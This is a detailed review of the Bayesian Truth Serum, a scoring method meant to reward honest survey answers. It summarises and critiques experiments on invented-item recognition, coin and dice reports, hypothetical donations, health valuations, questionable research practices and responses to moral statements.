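Prelec discussed two conditions that weaken or remove the reward for honesty. In the first, people already know how common each answer is, so they learn nothing more about this from their own opinions. For example, almost everyone who has looked up what share of people are left-handed knows the rough figure, and being left-handed is no reason to change the estimate. In such cases, no answer is likely to be surprisingly common.

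The incentive to answer honestly gradually weakens as people become more certain how common an opinion is. Suppose an opinion is equally likely to have the support of 20 or 80 per cent of people. Someone who holds it expects to score 0.56 more for saying so than for denying it. If the two possibilities are 45 and 55 per cent, the advantage of honesty is only about 0.02. Well-publicised polls could therefore make the method less effective on the questions that pollsters ask most often.

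In the second condition, people give the same answer for different reasons, which violates impersonal updating. Prelec's example is an exhibition of art that may be original or derivative. A quarter of the visitors are experts and the rest are laymen, and before seeing it everyone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it is original. Experts tend to like original work, and laymen slightly prefer derivative work. Everyone knows these figures:

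| | If it is original | If it is derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who like it | 70% | 10% |
| Laymen who like it | 10% | 20% |
| All visitors who like it | 25% | 17.5% |

A survey asks visitors only whether they liked an exhibition. A layman who liked it should conclude that it is probably derivative, because laymen prefer derivative exhibitions, and lower his probability that it is original from 25 to 14 per cent. Fewer visitors like derivative exhibitions than original ones, so he should also lower his estimate of the share of visitors who liked this one, from 19.4 to 18.6 per cent. An expert who liked it should raise her estimate to 22.8 per cent.

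The layman's own enjoyment is thus evidence that few people enjoyed the exhibition, the reverse of the false consensus effect. He should expect "liked it" to be surprisingly rare. In Prelec's table, his expected score is −66 for saying that he liked it and +12 for saying that he didn't. (These scores are in thousandths and use base-2 logarithms. In natural logarithms, they are about −0.046 and +0.008.) An expert who liked the exhibition still does best to say so, with an expected score of +191 for the truth and −57 for a lie.

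The remedy is to ask visitors whether they are experts as well, and to treat each combination of answers as a separate answer. In the same units, a layman who liked the exhibition then expects these scores:

| What he reports | Expected information score |
|---|---|
| Layman, liked it | +45 |
| Expert, disliked it | +33 |
| Layman, disliked it | −18 |
| Expert, liked it | −826 |

The truthful answer now scores highest, because everyone who gives the same combined answer draws the same conclusion from it. But he would lose only 0.012 points by pretending to be an expert who disliked the exhibition, since that answer also tends to be common when the exhibition is derivative.

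To apply this remedy, the organiser must know in advance which difference between respondents matters. Expertise is an obvious candidate at an art exhibition. On a question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, one person may say yes because of what she has read about animal suffering and another because his religion forbids it. The first may expect anyone who reads the same books to agree with her, while the second may think his view is common only among people of his faith. They give the same answer but draw different conclusions about everyone else, so unless the survey asks for their reasons, the proof no longer guarantees that either does best by telling the truth.

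## Tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum where honesty can be checked

Prelec's theorem assumes that respondents share the same starting beliefs and care only about their scores. To test whether the method makes real people more honest, researchers need questions where they can recognise dishonest answers. They have used made-up names, coins and dice with known odds, and donations that similar people made with real money.

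Better answers in such a test don't prove that Prelec's formula is responsible. Researchers usually tell participants that a scoring method rewards honesty, but don't explain how it works. Participants may become more honest because they believe this, and a made-up method might have the same effect. The formula itself matters only if honest answers earn more and participants notice this and respond. If they see no scores until they finish, the formula can't have influenced their answers.

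### Names that do not exist

In 1990 Delroy Paulhus and a colleague devised a survey that mixes real names and terms with invented ones. Anyone who claims to recognise an invented item is lying, careless or mistaken. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, used this survey in four experiments.

In the first, 133 people in two university laboratories said whether they recognised each of 72 items, 24 of them invented, and estimated how many others would claim to. Some participants heard that the scoring rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it, and that the top-scoring third would get 25 dollars each. The rest were asked to be honest and had a one-in-three chance of winning 25 dollars in a lottery. In each group, some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

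| Group | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 58% | 20% |
| Lottery, plus 10 cents per claim | 71% | 42% |
| BTS | 57% | 14% |
| BTS, plus 10 cents per claim | 57% | 14% |

The 10 cents doubled false claims in the lottery groups but had no effect in the BTS groups. People in the BTS groups also spent almost a minute longer on the survey, which suggests that some of the improvement came from people answering more carefully rather than more honestly.

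The score rewarded honesty in this experiment. In the last group, people earned an average of 3.03 dollars from their claims, and someone who claimed all 72 items would have earned 7.20. Lying for the extra 4.17 dollars would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of the 25-dollar bonus by less than 17 percentage points. But claiming an invented item had an average information score of −0.93, compared with +0.27 for denying it, so someone who claimed everything would have had almost no chance of the bonus.

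This depended on the honesty of the other participants. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the people who had the lottery and the 10 cents, although these scores did not affect their pay. In that group, claiming an invented item would have scored +0.23 and denying it only +0.08. False claims were more common than people predicted, perhaps because those who exaggerated didn't realise it and so didn't expect it of others. If the organiser had started paying by score at that point, people who claimed invented items would have earned more than those who denied them.

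In the first experiment, participants in the BTS groups saw their scores only at the end, so the results show the effect of the announcement and the promised bonus. In the second, 117 students took a 60-item online survey. After each item, those in the BTS groups saw how much each of the two answers paid, at $1.50 per point. The other students earned a flat 25 cents per item. Some students in each group earned another 25 cents for every claim.

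The results were similar. Students claimed 24 per cent of the invented items for flat pay, 55 per cent when claims earned extra, 13 per cent under BTS and 16 per cent under BTS with the extra pay. In this last group, the rate of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points from the first item to the last. These students seem to have been tempted by the 25 cents at first and then found that false claims lost them more than that. The other groups showed no such trend.

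Prelec's proof requires a very large group, but in this experiment false claims scored worse than denials at every sample size, from 10 to 36 people. Under BTS without the extra pay, students with higher total scores tended to claim fewer invented items (correlation of −0.60).

Claiming to recognise an invented item isn't always dishonest. More than half of the students in that group claimed to recognise the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43 per cent claimed to recognise an invented third *Sister Act* film. BTS hardly affected either figure, probably because people confused these items with real ones. The list of invented items also included "capacitance", a real term in physics. Claims to recognise Vicente Fox, a former president of Mexico, fell by 19 percentage points under BTS. Either bluffers had stopped bluffing or people who vaguely knew the name had become too cautious.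 The survey can't show which happened, because nobody knows which students had really heard of him.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2019), in *Incentives in Surveys*, later gave 864 Americans a shorter test with eight real language terms and four invented ones. Participants who answered in the ordinary way claimed about 32 per cent of the invented terms, and BTS pay did not significantly reduce these false claims. Baillon and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier work, where they write that BTS reduced false claims only when people also earned money for claims. But in Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, BTS nearly halved false claims without such payments.

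The two tests differed in ways that could explain the results. Baillon and colleagues warned everyone that some terms were invented, which may have removed the easiest false claims. Two of their four invented terms were "interjunction" and "capacitance".

### Payments without an explanation

Weaver and Prelec's third experiment came closest to isolating the effect of the score. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, without mentioning honesty. These people made no predictions, and after each answer they saw a payment based on the BTS scores from the second experiment.

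They claimed 19 per cent of the invented items overall, more than the students who had heard about BTS (13 per cent) but fewer than those on flat pay (24 per cent). They improved with experience, and on the last 15 items they made the fewest false claims of the three groups, although only the difference from the flat-pay group was statistically significant. Since nobody had told them that honesty paid, they must have learned from the payments.

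However, the 27 people were scored against students who had heard that honesty would be rewarded, so false claims already carried a penalty. If they had been scored against one another, with no reason to expect honesty, false claims might have paid well. The questions were also unusually easy to learn from. A person who loses money for false claims about two unfamiliar names can guess that she will lose money on a third, but losing money for saying that she is unhappy in her marriage would teach her very little about how to answer a question on eating meat.

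In the fourth experiment, 70 people either answered under BTS or signed a voluntary oath to be honest. Everyone also earned 15 cents for each item they claimed. The BTS group claimed 21 per cent of the invented items and the oath group claimed 52 per cent. Every participant had one treatment or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the oath helped. Breaking the oath carried no financial penalty, whereas a false claim under BTS usually reduced a person's pay. The comparison therefore shows that people made fewer false claims under a financial penalty than under an oath, but not that the penalty had to come from Prelec's formula.

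Another experiment raises the same doubt. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen compared social and financial incentives for online workers doing a content analysis task. They called BTS and a punishment for disagreement the two "clear front-runners" in a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The social incentives had no measurable effect. Punishing disagreement can work well on a task with correct answers, because careful workers will usually agree, but on a question of opinion it would encourage people in the minority to hide their views.

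Weaver and Prelec thought that explaining the formula might confuse people or encourage them to game the system. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found support for the first concern when they tested a different rule, the binarized scoring rule, which pays a fixed prize with a probability that depends on the accuracy of a person's forecast. Participants knew the true probability, so the researchers could tell when they misreported it. Although the rule rewards honesty and participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40 per cent of reports were wrong, and only 15 per cent of people consistently told the truth. But if organisers keep a formula secret, respondents have to take their word that it rewards honesty.

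### Coins and dice

Coins and dice let researchers measure dishonesty in a group without knowing who lied. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues had 3,854 American online workers toss a coin five times in private and report the results. They earned 1 cent for each head they reported. Of these workers, 1,822 also read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top-scoring third would get a 50-cent bonus. They didn't see their scores while reporting.

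If everyone had reported honestly, about half the reported tosses should have been tails. The reported share of tails was 43 per cent in the control group and 47 per cent in the BTS group. Assuming nobody reported a head as a tail, people misreported about 14 per cent of their tails as heads in the control group and about 6 per cent in the BTS group. Frank and colleagues also paid a control group as much as BTS participants earned on average, but this did not make people more honest.

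This is a clear improvement in honesty, but the theory doesn't explain it. Unlike the coin in Prelec's example, an ordinary coin is known to be fair, so one person's toss gives no information about other people's. If everyone is honest and expects others to be, heads and tails both have an expected information score of zero.

If some people lie, the score depends on how well the group predicts the lying. Suppose 57 per cent of reported tosses are heads, as in the control group. If everyone predicts 54 per cent, "heads" scores +0.05 and "tails" −0.07, so the score rewards people who report tails as heads. If everyone predicts 60 per cent, "heads" scores −0.05 and "tails" +0.07.

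Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others. They took this as support for the BTS assumption that people treat their own answers as evidence about other people's. But honest people have no reason to do this when they are flipping a fair coin. A likelier explanation is that people who cheated expected others to cheat too. Someone who cheated might then expect "heads" to be surprisingly common, and so see the BTS score as another reason to lie.

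Their dice experiment compared hidden scores with visible ones. About 3,000 workers reported five rolls each and earned 1 cent for every point they reported. One BTS group saw no scores, while another saw the current information score next to each of the six numbers before choosing. The researchers measured how far each group's reported rolls were from an even spread, using a statistic that is larger when the reports are less plausible. The statistic was 387 for the control group, 148 with hidden scores and 101 with visible ones. Most of the improvement therefore occurred even when scores were hidden, and the difference between the two BTS groups could have been due to chance.

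When Frank and colleagues compared the totals of five rolls instead, the group with visible scores came significantly closer to the honest pattern. This measure depends heavily on a few bold liars, because five sixes come up only about once in 7,776 attempts. People can also see from the scores which number pays best, so someone who has rolled a two and sees a high score next to the four has a new reason to lie.

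The researchers acknowledge that the improvement with hidden scores may come from "nothing more than the threat of an honesty measuring algorithm", which they compare to the threat of an angry god. Their instructions called the method an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, although it can't detect whether an individual is lying. If the threat caused the improvement, it may stop working once people learn that the method can't catch them.

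Their third experiment had no honest distribution to compare the answers with. About 1,900 workers chose how much they would like to be paid for a quiz on state capitals, from 10 cents to 1 dollar, then took it for that amount. Fewer people asked for the full dollar in the BTS groups. With visible scores, more people chose 80 cents and fewer chose 50. Because BTS had made people more honest about coins and dice, Frank and colleagues infer that it improved these answers too. But a worker who says she would like a dollar is probably telling the truth, so fewer requests for a dollar may not mean more honesty. The extra choices of 80 cents could mean that people followed the scores on the screen.

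### Real payments as the benchmark

Several researchers have tested whether BTS can close the gap between what people say they would give and what they actually give. In *A penny for your thoughts*, Barrage and Lee (2010) told participants what BTS was for but not how it worked, a format they called "faith-based". They asked people in China whether to donate 30 yuan (about 4.50 dollars) for disaster-relief tents or a hotline for pollution victims, according to Lee (2023) in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*.

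In Weaver and Prelec's fifth experiment, people voted on giving 4 dollars to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public agency. In the group with real money, the majority's choice applied to everyone. Lee's own experiment was also a majority vote, with 380 people, on giving 5 dollars to a children's cancer hospital. The table shows the percentage in favour in each group.

| Cause | Real money | Hypothetical | Hypothetical with BTS |
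|---|---|---|---|
| Tents (Barrage and Lee) | 48 | 79 | 77 |
| Hotline (Barrage and Lee) | 32 | 83 | 55 |
| Arts agency (Weaver and Prelec) | 44 | 76 | 47 |
| Children's hospital (Lee) | 30 | 61 | 45 |

BTS closed nearly the whole gap for the arts agency, about half of it for the hotline and the hospital, and almost none for the tents. The arts result is rather uncertain. Only 114 people took part, split into four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between BTS and real money. A second BTS group, which had practised on the recognition survey first, voted 50 per cent in favour.

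A footnote in Weaver and Prelec's article makes it hard to attribute the arts result to the formula. In the BTS group without practice, a vote in favour had an information score of +0.35 and a vote against had −0.10. BTS participants voted against the donation more often than the hypothetical group, although voting against earned them less. They didn't know the scores when they voted, so they must have been responding to the instructions. This one result doesn't refute the theory, because the formula rewards honesty only on average.

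Weaver and Prelec suggest that the instructions may explain why their result was better than Barrage and Lee's. Lee suggests instead that people find it harder to refuse tents for disaster victims than money for the arts, because refusing makes them feel selfish. The hospital result fits Lee's explanation, but the studies also differed in country, sample and wording.

Barrage and Lee had more success with consequentiality. When participants believed their answers could have real consequences, their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those given with real money. This supports Carson and Groves, who prefer making a survey consequential to correcting it with a script. Researchers who can truthfully say that answers may affect a decision may therefore not need BTS for questions like these, but they can seldom say so when asking about private opinions.

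Lee also asked people how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a week. The median was $4.94 in the hypothetical group, $5.03 with BTS, and $15.61 in a group where the researcher would carry out one choice for one person in a hundred. For Instagram, the medians were $3.80, $4.84 and $12.95. BTS made no significant difference for either app. In a third experiment, people chose the best and worst of several options, such as losing an app or earning less, and BTS again had no detectable effect.

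A cheap-talk script brought the answers closer to the real ones. In it, Lee told people that real and hypothetical answers differ, but not in which direction. People who read it along with the BTS instructions supported the hospital donation 29.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the real figure. Their median price for Facebook was 11.58 dollars. The script thus seems to have lowered donations and raised prices, which is hard to explain if such scripts merely make people more cautious about spending.

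The real price of giving up Facebook was also an imperfect benchmark, because people in that group had to agree to share the address of their page and let the researcher check that they had deactivated it. When Lee asked new participants to imagine the same monitoring, with both the script and BTS, the median price rose to 15.00 dollars. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from a dislike of being monitored.

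Even with a perfect benchmark, a gap would not prove that people were dishonest, because they may have mispredicted their own choices, as people in the Cambridge study seem to have done. BTS gives them a reason to report what they believe about themselves, and perhaps to think harder about it, but they can still be wrong about what they will do.

### Health questions without an answer key

Health policy relies on figures that health economists get by asking people about choices no experimenter could carry out. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living with an illness for the rest of her life and a treatment that either cures her or kills her at once. In a time trade-off, she chooses between a longer life with the illness, such as ten years, and a shorter life in full health. If she would accept 7.5 healthy years but not 6, a year with the illness is worth between 60 and 75 per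 cent of a healthy year to her.

In *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026) asked standard gamble (SG) and time trade-off (TTO) questions, which measure how people value health states, with and without BTS pay. They ran one experiment with 498 Dutch students and another with 1,298 members of the American public. BTS pay made no difference to individual choices or average values. The researchers conclude that hypothetical questions seem valid for valuing health states.

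The experiments compare incentivised answers with hypothetical ones, and neither set can be checked against real choices about illness and death. The two sets of answers would match if people were already honest and careful, but also if both groups made the same mistakes and BTS did not correct them.

In the American experiment, some questions came with a default answer, which the researchers added deliberately to distort responses. People randomly assigned to see a default should value health in the same way as everyone else, so any difference between the groups is an error caused by the default. The default changed answers to the time trade-off question, and paying people according to the BTS did not correct them. For that question at least, the lack of a BTS effect is only weak evidence that the hypothetical answers were sound.

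The 2019 study had also used defaults. Participants answered by dragging buttons into boxes, and in some groups the boxes already held an answer that they could accept with a single click. Across the whole survey, defaults shifted answers by about 8 percentage points without BTS pay and 5 with it. The reduction was in questions about emotions, such as whether people had felt a lot of stress or enjoyment the day before, and Baillon and colleagues attribute it mainly to greater effort. BTS pay did not reduce the effect of the default on the health questions, which took longer to answer. Without defaults, BTS pay had no detectable effect on either kind of question.

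## Trials on sensitive and moral opinions

People who claim to know an invented word or report an extra head in a series of coin flips have little at stake beyond a few cents. They have stronger reasons to mislead researchers about misconduct at work or unpopular moral views, and researchers usually can't check those answers. Trials of the Bayesian Truth Serum on such questions have had mixed results, including more admissions, no detectable effect, and the opposite of what the researchers expected.

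### Psychologists on their own research

In 2012 Prelec and two colleagues published a survey of research psychologists. They emailed 5,964 academics at major American universities and asked whether they had ever used any of ten questionable research practices, from leaving some measurements out of a paper to falsifying data. Of the 2,155 who responded, a third did not finish the survey.

The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their own scores. They promised to give money to a charity that each respondent picked from a list of five. They simply promised the control group a donation, but in the BTS group its size depended on respondents' scores under Prelec's formula. The researchers didn't explain the formula to the BTS group, but they said that it rewarded truthful answers and linked to the article in *Science*. Psychologists in this group could therefore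 expect a lie to reduce the donation, and the researchers hoped that this would raise the moral stakes of each answer.

Respondents also estimated what percentage of psychologists had used each practice, and what percentage of those would admit it. Multiplying the two estimates gives a forecast of the percentage who will say yes. For example, a respondent who thinks that 40 per cent have used a practice and that half of those would admit it expects 20 per cent to say yes.

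The table shows the percentage who admitted five of the ten practices.

| Practice | Control group | BTS group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6 | 22.5 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 |

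After a correction for testing ten practices, only the differences for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant. Across the nine practices other than falsifying data, the average admission rate rose from 33.0 to 36.6 per cent.

Prelec's team found that BTS had more effect on practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as one would expect if people lie most about their worst behaviour. But that pattern depended heavily on the question about falsifying data, and without it the correlation could have been due to chance. If about a thousand people in each group answered that question, roughly 6 admitted falsifying data in the control group and 17 in the BTS group.

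Few psychologists would confess to fraud they hadn't committed, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. However, the researchers acknowledged that they had both asked the BTS group to be honest and rewarded honesty, and that they couldn't separate the effects of the request and the reward.

The wording of the answers may matter more than either. In a smaller survey, the same team asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. That is an increase of about 60 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for BTS in the main survey. Someone who once dropped an awkward result may feel that "no" describes her better than "yes", and a "once or twice" option lets her admit it without an added incentive.

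Participants who admitted a practice also rated how defensible their own use of it was, averaging 1.70 on a scale from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible). Later, 504 of the participants rated the same practices in general, whether or not they had used them, and the averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 across fields of psychology. The higher ratings people gave their own conduct may be self-serving, but they cover only occasions when people had decided to use a practice, and some of them had good reasons.

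### What a "yes" meant

Some researchers may have answered yes without having done anything wrong. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, pointed out that a careful researcher may run dozens of extra analyses and leave most of them out because no journal would print them. She would honestly have to answer yes to the first question in the table. Hardly anyone could honestly answer no to the second, because journals seldom give space to failed pilot studies. People also dislike giving the same answer to every question on a list, so a blameless respondent may look for something to say yes to.

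Both groups answered the same questions, so ambiguity alone can't explain why the BTS group admitted more. But a promise to reward truthfulness may have led people to read the questions more literally. The psychologist with the dozens of extra analyses might then have answered yes instead of no without revealing anything she had wanted to hide.

Fiedler and Schwarz objected mainly to asking whether psychologists had "ever" done something, because this counts someone who misreported one result in a long career the same as someone who does it in every paper. They surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Society, reworded seven of the ten questions to exclude innocent cases, and asked those who said yes how often they had done it. Forty-seven per cent said they had at least once presented an unexpected result as predicted, but averaged over all respondents, this happened in about 10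 per cent of published findings. For rounding a result down so that it counts as statistically significant, the figures were 22 and 3.9 per cent.

Admission rates were generally lower in Germany than in the United States, but not for every practice. In Germany, 47 per cent admitted having presented an unexpected result as predicted, compared with 35 per cent in the American BTS group. Fiedler and Schwarz offered no reward for honesty, but warned respondents that they would check the results with a statistical method called a "stochastic lie detector" and discard them if the answers were biased.

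A small test of theirs is more troubling for the truth serum, which needs sensible forecasts. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate how often researchers used each practice, as a percentage of all the hypotheses they tested. The estimates were nearly identical to the share of researchers who had ever used the practice, when they should have been far lower. The students may have been judging how familiar each practice sounded, regardless of what they were asked. If respondents in a BTS survey forecast in the same way, an answer can be surprisingly common for reasons unrelated to honesty.

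Prelec's team also estimated how common each practice was by combining the admission rate with respondents' guesses about their colleagues. They concluded that about 9 per cent of psychologists had falsified data, five times the share who admitted it under BTS. The difference comes entirely from respondents' opinions of one another.

### Hiding the answer instead of paying for it

An older way to get people to admit things in surveys is to make it impossible to tell who has admitted what. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed the randomised response technique for this purpose. In one version, a psychologist secretly rolls a die. If it shows 1 to 5, she says whether the statement "I have falsified data" is true of her. If it shows 6, she says whether "I have never falsified data" is true. Only she knows which statement she is answering, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate her.

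The researcher can still estimate the share for the whole group. If a share *s* have falsified data and everyone follows the rules, the share who say yes is (5/6)*s* + (1/6)(1 − *s*). If 36.7 per cent say yes, *s* is 30 per cent. The die adds noise, so in this example the researcher needs about two and a half times as many people to match the precision of honest answers to a direct question.

A later version, the crosswise model, replaces the die with something like a birthday. Respondents see the sensitive statement next to a harmless one, such as "My mother was born in January or February", and say only whether their answers to the two are the same. List experiments, which ask only how many statements on a list are true, offer similar protection.

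These methods make honesty less risky, whereas BTS increases the reward for it. They may help a psychologist who fears for her job, but not one who answers carelessly, because they add instructions that she could get wrong. Randomised response is also awkward to combine with BTS, because it conceals each person's own answer, which BTS needs to calculate a score.

Even a few careless respondents can distort the estimate. Suppose nobody has falsified data, but one person in ten ignores the die and answers at random. About 20 per cent of the group will say yes, and the formula will give an estimate that 5 per cent have falsified data. In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann looked for such errors in the crosswise model and the list experiment, because these methods can count "innocent" people as "guilty".

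Researchers have often assumed that whichever of these methods produces more admissions is more accurate. That assumption fails if mistakes also produce admissions. *Controlling social desirability bias*, a study of an extended crosswise model, concluded that its result could mean either that the method had worked or that careless answers had inflated the estimate, and that its data couldn't settle which. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) avoided the assumption by validating several of these methods at the level of individual respondents.

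Prelec's team relied on the same rule but had better grounds for it. If even one in ten of their control group had answered a direct yes-or-no question at random, about 5 per cent would have admitted to falsifying data. Only 0.6 per cent did, so few people can have confessed to it by accident.

### Lightbulbs, torture and truth

The rule does not help with opinions, because respondents have nothing to confess. Experimental philosophers ask ordinary people for their views on philosophical cases, usually online and for a flat fee. Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, argued that paying a flat fee has probably led to poorer data, and proposed that the field adopt BTS.

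One study tested the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) on 402 people, using seven cases from published studies. In one case, Charlie wants to learn how to change a lightbulb and goes to a library for a manual. Pranksters have replaced all but one of the copies with fakes that give wrong instructions, and by luck he takes the genuine one. Participants say whether he knows how to change a lightbulb. Another case asks whether it is permissible to torture a terrorist who knows how to defuse a bomb. In a third, a woman with a brain tumour rams her neighbour's car in a rage she can't control, and participants say whether she is responsible. The BTS group read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third would get an extra pound.

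By Schoenegger's main test, the pattern of answers changed significantly in four of the seven cases: the lightbulb, a government message urging people to pay their taxes, a statement about the nature of truth, and a man whose every choice follows inevitably from the past. Answers to the two most obviously moral cases hardly changed. Sixty-eight per cent of the control group and 70 per cent of the BTS group agreed that torture was permissible. For the woman's responsibility, the figures were 34 and 29 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

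Even four is a generous count, because the main test treated the control group's answers as an exact record of what people say without BTS, when they were only a sample. In the tax case, one person in the control group chose the highest answer on the scale, compared with six in the BTS group, and that difference accounts for about three-quarters of the test statistic. A test that allowed for chance in both groups found significant changes only for the lightbulb and the statement about truth, and another test found none.

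On the lightbulb question, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed rose from 5 to 27 per cent, a large change that is hard to interpret. Some people may have been admitting that they weren't sure what counts as knowing how, and others may have been avoiding a puzzle. On the statement about truth, answers moved away from the middle, with more people strongly agreeing and more strongly disagreeing. Schoenegger accepted that nobody could say in advance which answers would be more honest, so he tested only whether answers changed.

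The BTS group also had to predict, after each case, how everyone else would answer, while the control group didn't. Making those predictions might have changed people's answers even without any reward for honesty.

### The replication

Schoenegger repeated the experiment with the psychologist Steven Verheyen in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*. The paper is a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect any data. Schoenegger and Verheyen recruited 706 people in Britain and divided them into four groups.

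| Group | People | When they predicted others' answers | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 178 | After all seven cases | None |
| Additional money | 185 | After all seven cases | 1 pound for the top third on "quality" |
| Prediction | 173 | With each case | None |
| BTS | 170 | With each case | 1 pound for the top third on "truthfulness" |

This design separates the effects of the method's parts. If a chance of extra money is enough to change people's answers, the additional-money group should answer like the BTS group, and if making predictions is enough, the prediction group should. The first two groups also made predictions, which kept the workload similar, but only after they had given all their own answers and could no longer change them.

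Schoenegger and Verheyen ran seven tests, so they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.007. None of the seven cases differed significantly between the BTS and no-incentive groups. The closest was a question about modesty, with a p-value of 0.007006. It would have been significant if they hadn't rounded the threshold down from 0.00714 (0.05/7). Even then, it would hardly support the original finding, because modesty wasn't one of the four cases that had changed the first time.

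The average difference also fell. Schoenegger and Verheyen measured it with Cramér's V, which is zero when two groups answer identically and rises as their answers diverge. It was 0.117 in the first experiment and 0.087 in this one. Those figures understate the drop, because 0.117 was calculated from the number of people in both groups and 0.087 from the number in the BTS group alone. The first experiment's average would be about 0.16 if it were calculated from the BTS group alone.

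With groups of this size, a method that did nothing would produce an average V of about 0.10, because V can't be negative and chance alone pushes it above zero. The V of 0.087 therefore gives no positive reason to think that a small effect exists. Zoltan Dienes, a reviewer whose comments appear in Ostojic (2022), *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design*, noted that the experiment was only large enough to detect effects of 0.1. He argued that if 0.1 was of interest, so was 0.09, and that the researchers should "reserve judgment" rather than report a failure to replicate. They still reported a failure to replicate but added his caution. Dienes was right that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

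The BTS group differed significantly from the additional-money group on two cases and from the prediction group on one. In an unplanned comparison, the prediction group also differed from the no-incentive group on the statement about truth. Schoenegger and Verheyen take this as weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own. The evidence is very weak, because tests that allow for chance variation in both groups being compared found no significant differences in any comparison.

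The idea is still plausible, because someone who has to predict how many people would strongly disagree with her may think of their reasons and soften her view. This would be a drawback even if every respondent were honest, since a survey is supposed to measure opinions without changing them. A researcher could guard against it by asking for predictions at the end, which is when the no-incentive group made theirs.

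### Ten unpopular statements

The philosophical cases gave people little reason to lie, because their answers were unlikely to make others think badly of them. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), another registered report, used statements that people might be ashamed to agree with. Four were about hierarchy between groups, including "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Three were about whether men are now at a disadvantage, and three were about older people.

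The 877 participants, from six English-speaking countries, rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, so their totals could range from 10 to 50. They rated five statements in one session and the other five at least two days later. One group received only a fee. Participants in the other two groups read about the truth-telling algorithm and could earn a 50 pence bonus for each session in which they scored in the top half. Neville and Williams suspected that earlier trials had failed because participants didn't believe in the bonus, so they paid one of these groups its first bonus before the second session. All three groups predicted other people's answers, so that task can't explain any difference between them.

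Neville and Williams expected BTS to bring out more agreement with the unpopular statements. It was lower.

| Group | Average total |
|---|---|
| Fee only | 25.0 |
| BTS | 23.1 |
| BTS with early payment | 22.9 |

The difference between the fee-only group and the two BTS groups was 0.36 standard deviations, which is between small and medium by the usual convention. Paying the first bonus early made no detectable difference, which suggests that distrust wasn't the main obstacle. However, a quarter of the people who were due an early payment were wrong about what share of participants would get a bonus, so some of them may not have understood what the early payment was for.

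Most of the change came from four statements. In the BTS groups, people agreed less that men have worse chances than women in the job market, that doctors spend too much time on sickly older people, and that younger workers are usually more productive. They were also less willing to agree with the fourth statement, "Men are not particularly discriminated against", which was the direction Neville and Williams had predicted. The other six statements showed no significant difference.

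Neville and Williams offer two explanations. One is that the method backfired. People who knew that an algorithm would examine their answers may have felt watched and tried to please the researchers, and 50 pence may have been too little to make up for the discomfort of giving an unpopular answer. If so, agreement with the most offensive statements should have fallen, but none of the four about group hierarchy changed significantly. Perhaps so few people agreed with those to begin with that agreement could not fall much further. It is harder to explain why people who wanted to please the researchers would become less willing to say that men face no particular discrimination.

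Their other explanation is that they misjudged which opinions people are ashamed of. Two-thirds of the participants were between 25 and 44, and among people that age it may be quite acceptable to say that younger people are more productive. Lower agreement could then mean that participants thought about the claim instead of repeating a common view. This explanation fits the productivity claim well, but not the claim about doctors and sickly old people, which would sound harsh in any group. There was also little sign of extra thought. The BTS group without early payment took longer over the first session, but total times didn't differ significantly between the groups.

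A third possibility is that people misunderstood what the algorithm would reward. The four statements that drew different answers sound like factual claims about job prospects, discrimination, doctors' time, and productivity. Someone who reads that researchers will score her "truthfulness" might try to give the correct answer instead of her own opinion. But at least one of the statements whose answers didn't change, that men have more responsibilities and fewer benefits, also sounds factual.

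It would be worth ruling out a mistake in the data before choosing among these explanations. A test for differences in the median answer to the productivity statement gave a chi-squared of 452 in a sample of 877, so the groups' answers hardly overlapped. A promise of 50 pence would not ordinarily change people's opinions of older workers that much. The survey software could have produced shifts of this size, including one in the opposite direction, if it had recorded one group's answers to a few statements on a reversed scale. Neville and Williams have made their data public, so other researchers can check.

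### Which answer is the honest one

Neville and Williams treated greater agreement with the statements as greater honesty, so when agreement fell, they could only conclude that the method had failed or that they had misjudged the statements. Before they collected any data, a reviewer had identified this "more-is-better" assumption in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Review of the Stage 1 RR “Does truth pay?”*. The assumption is reasonable for scientific fraud, where almost everyone who lies does so in the same direction, but people can misreport their opinions in either direction.

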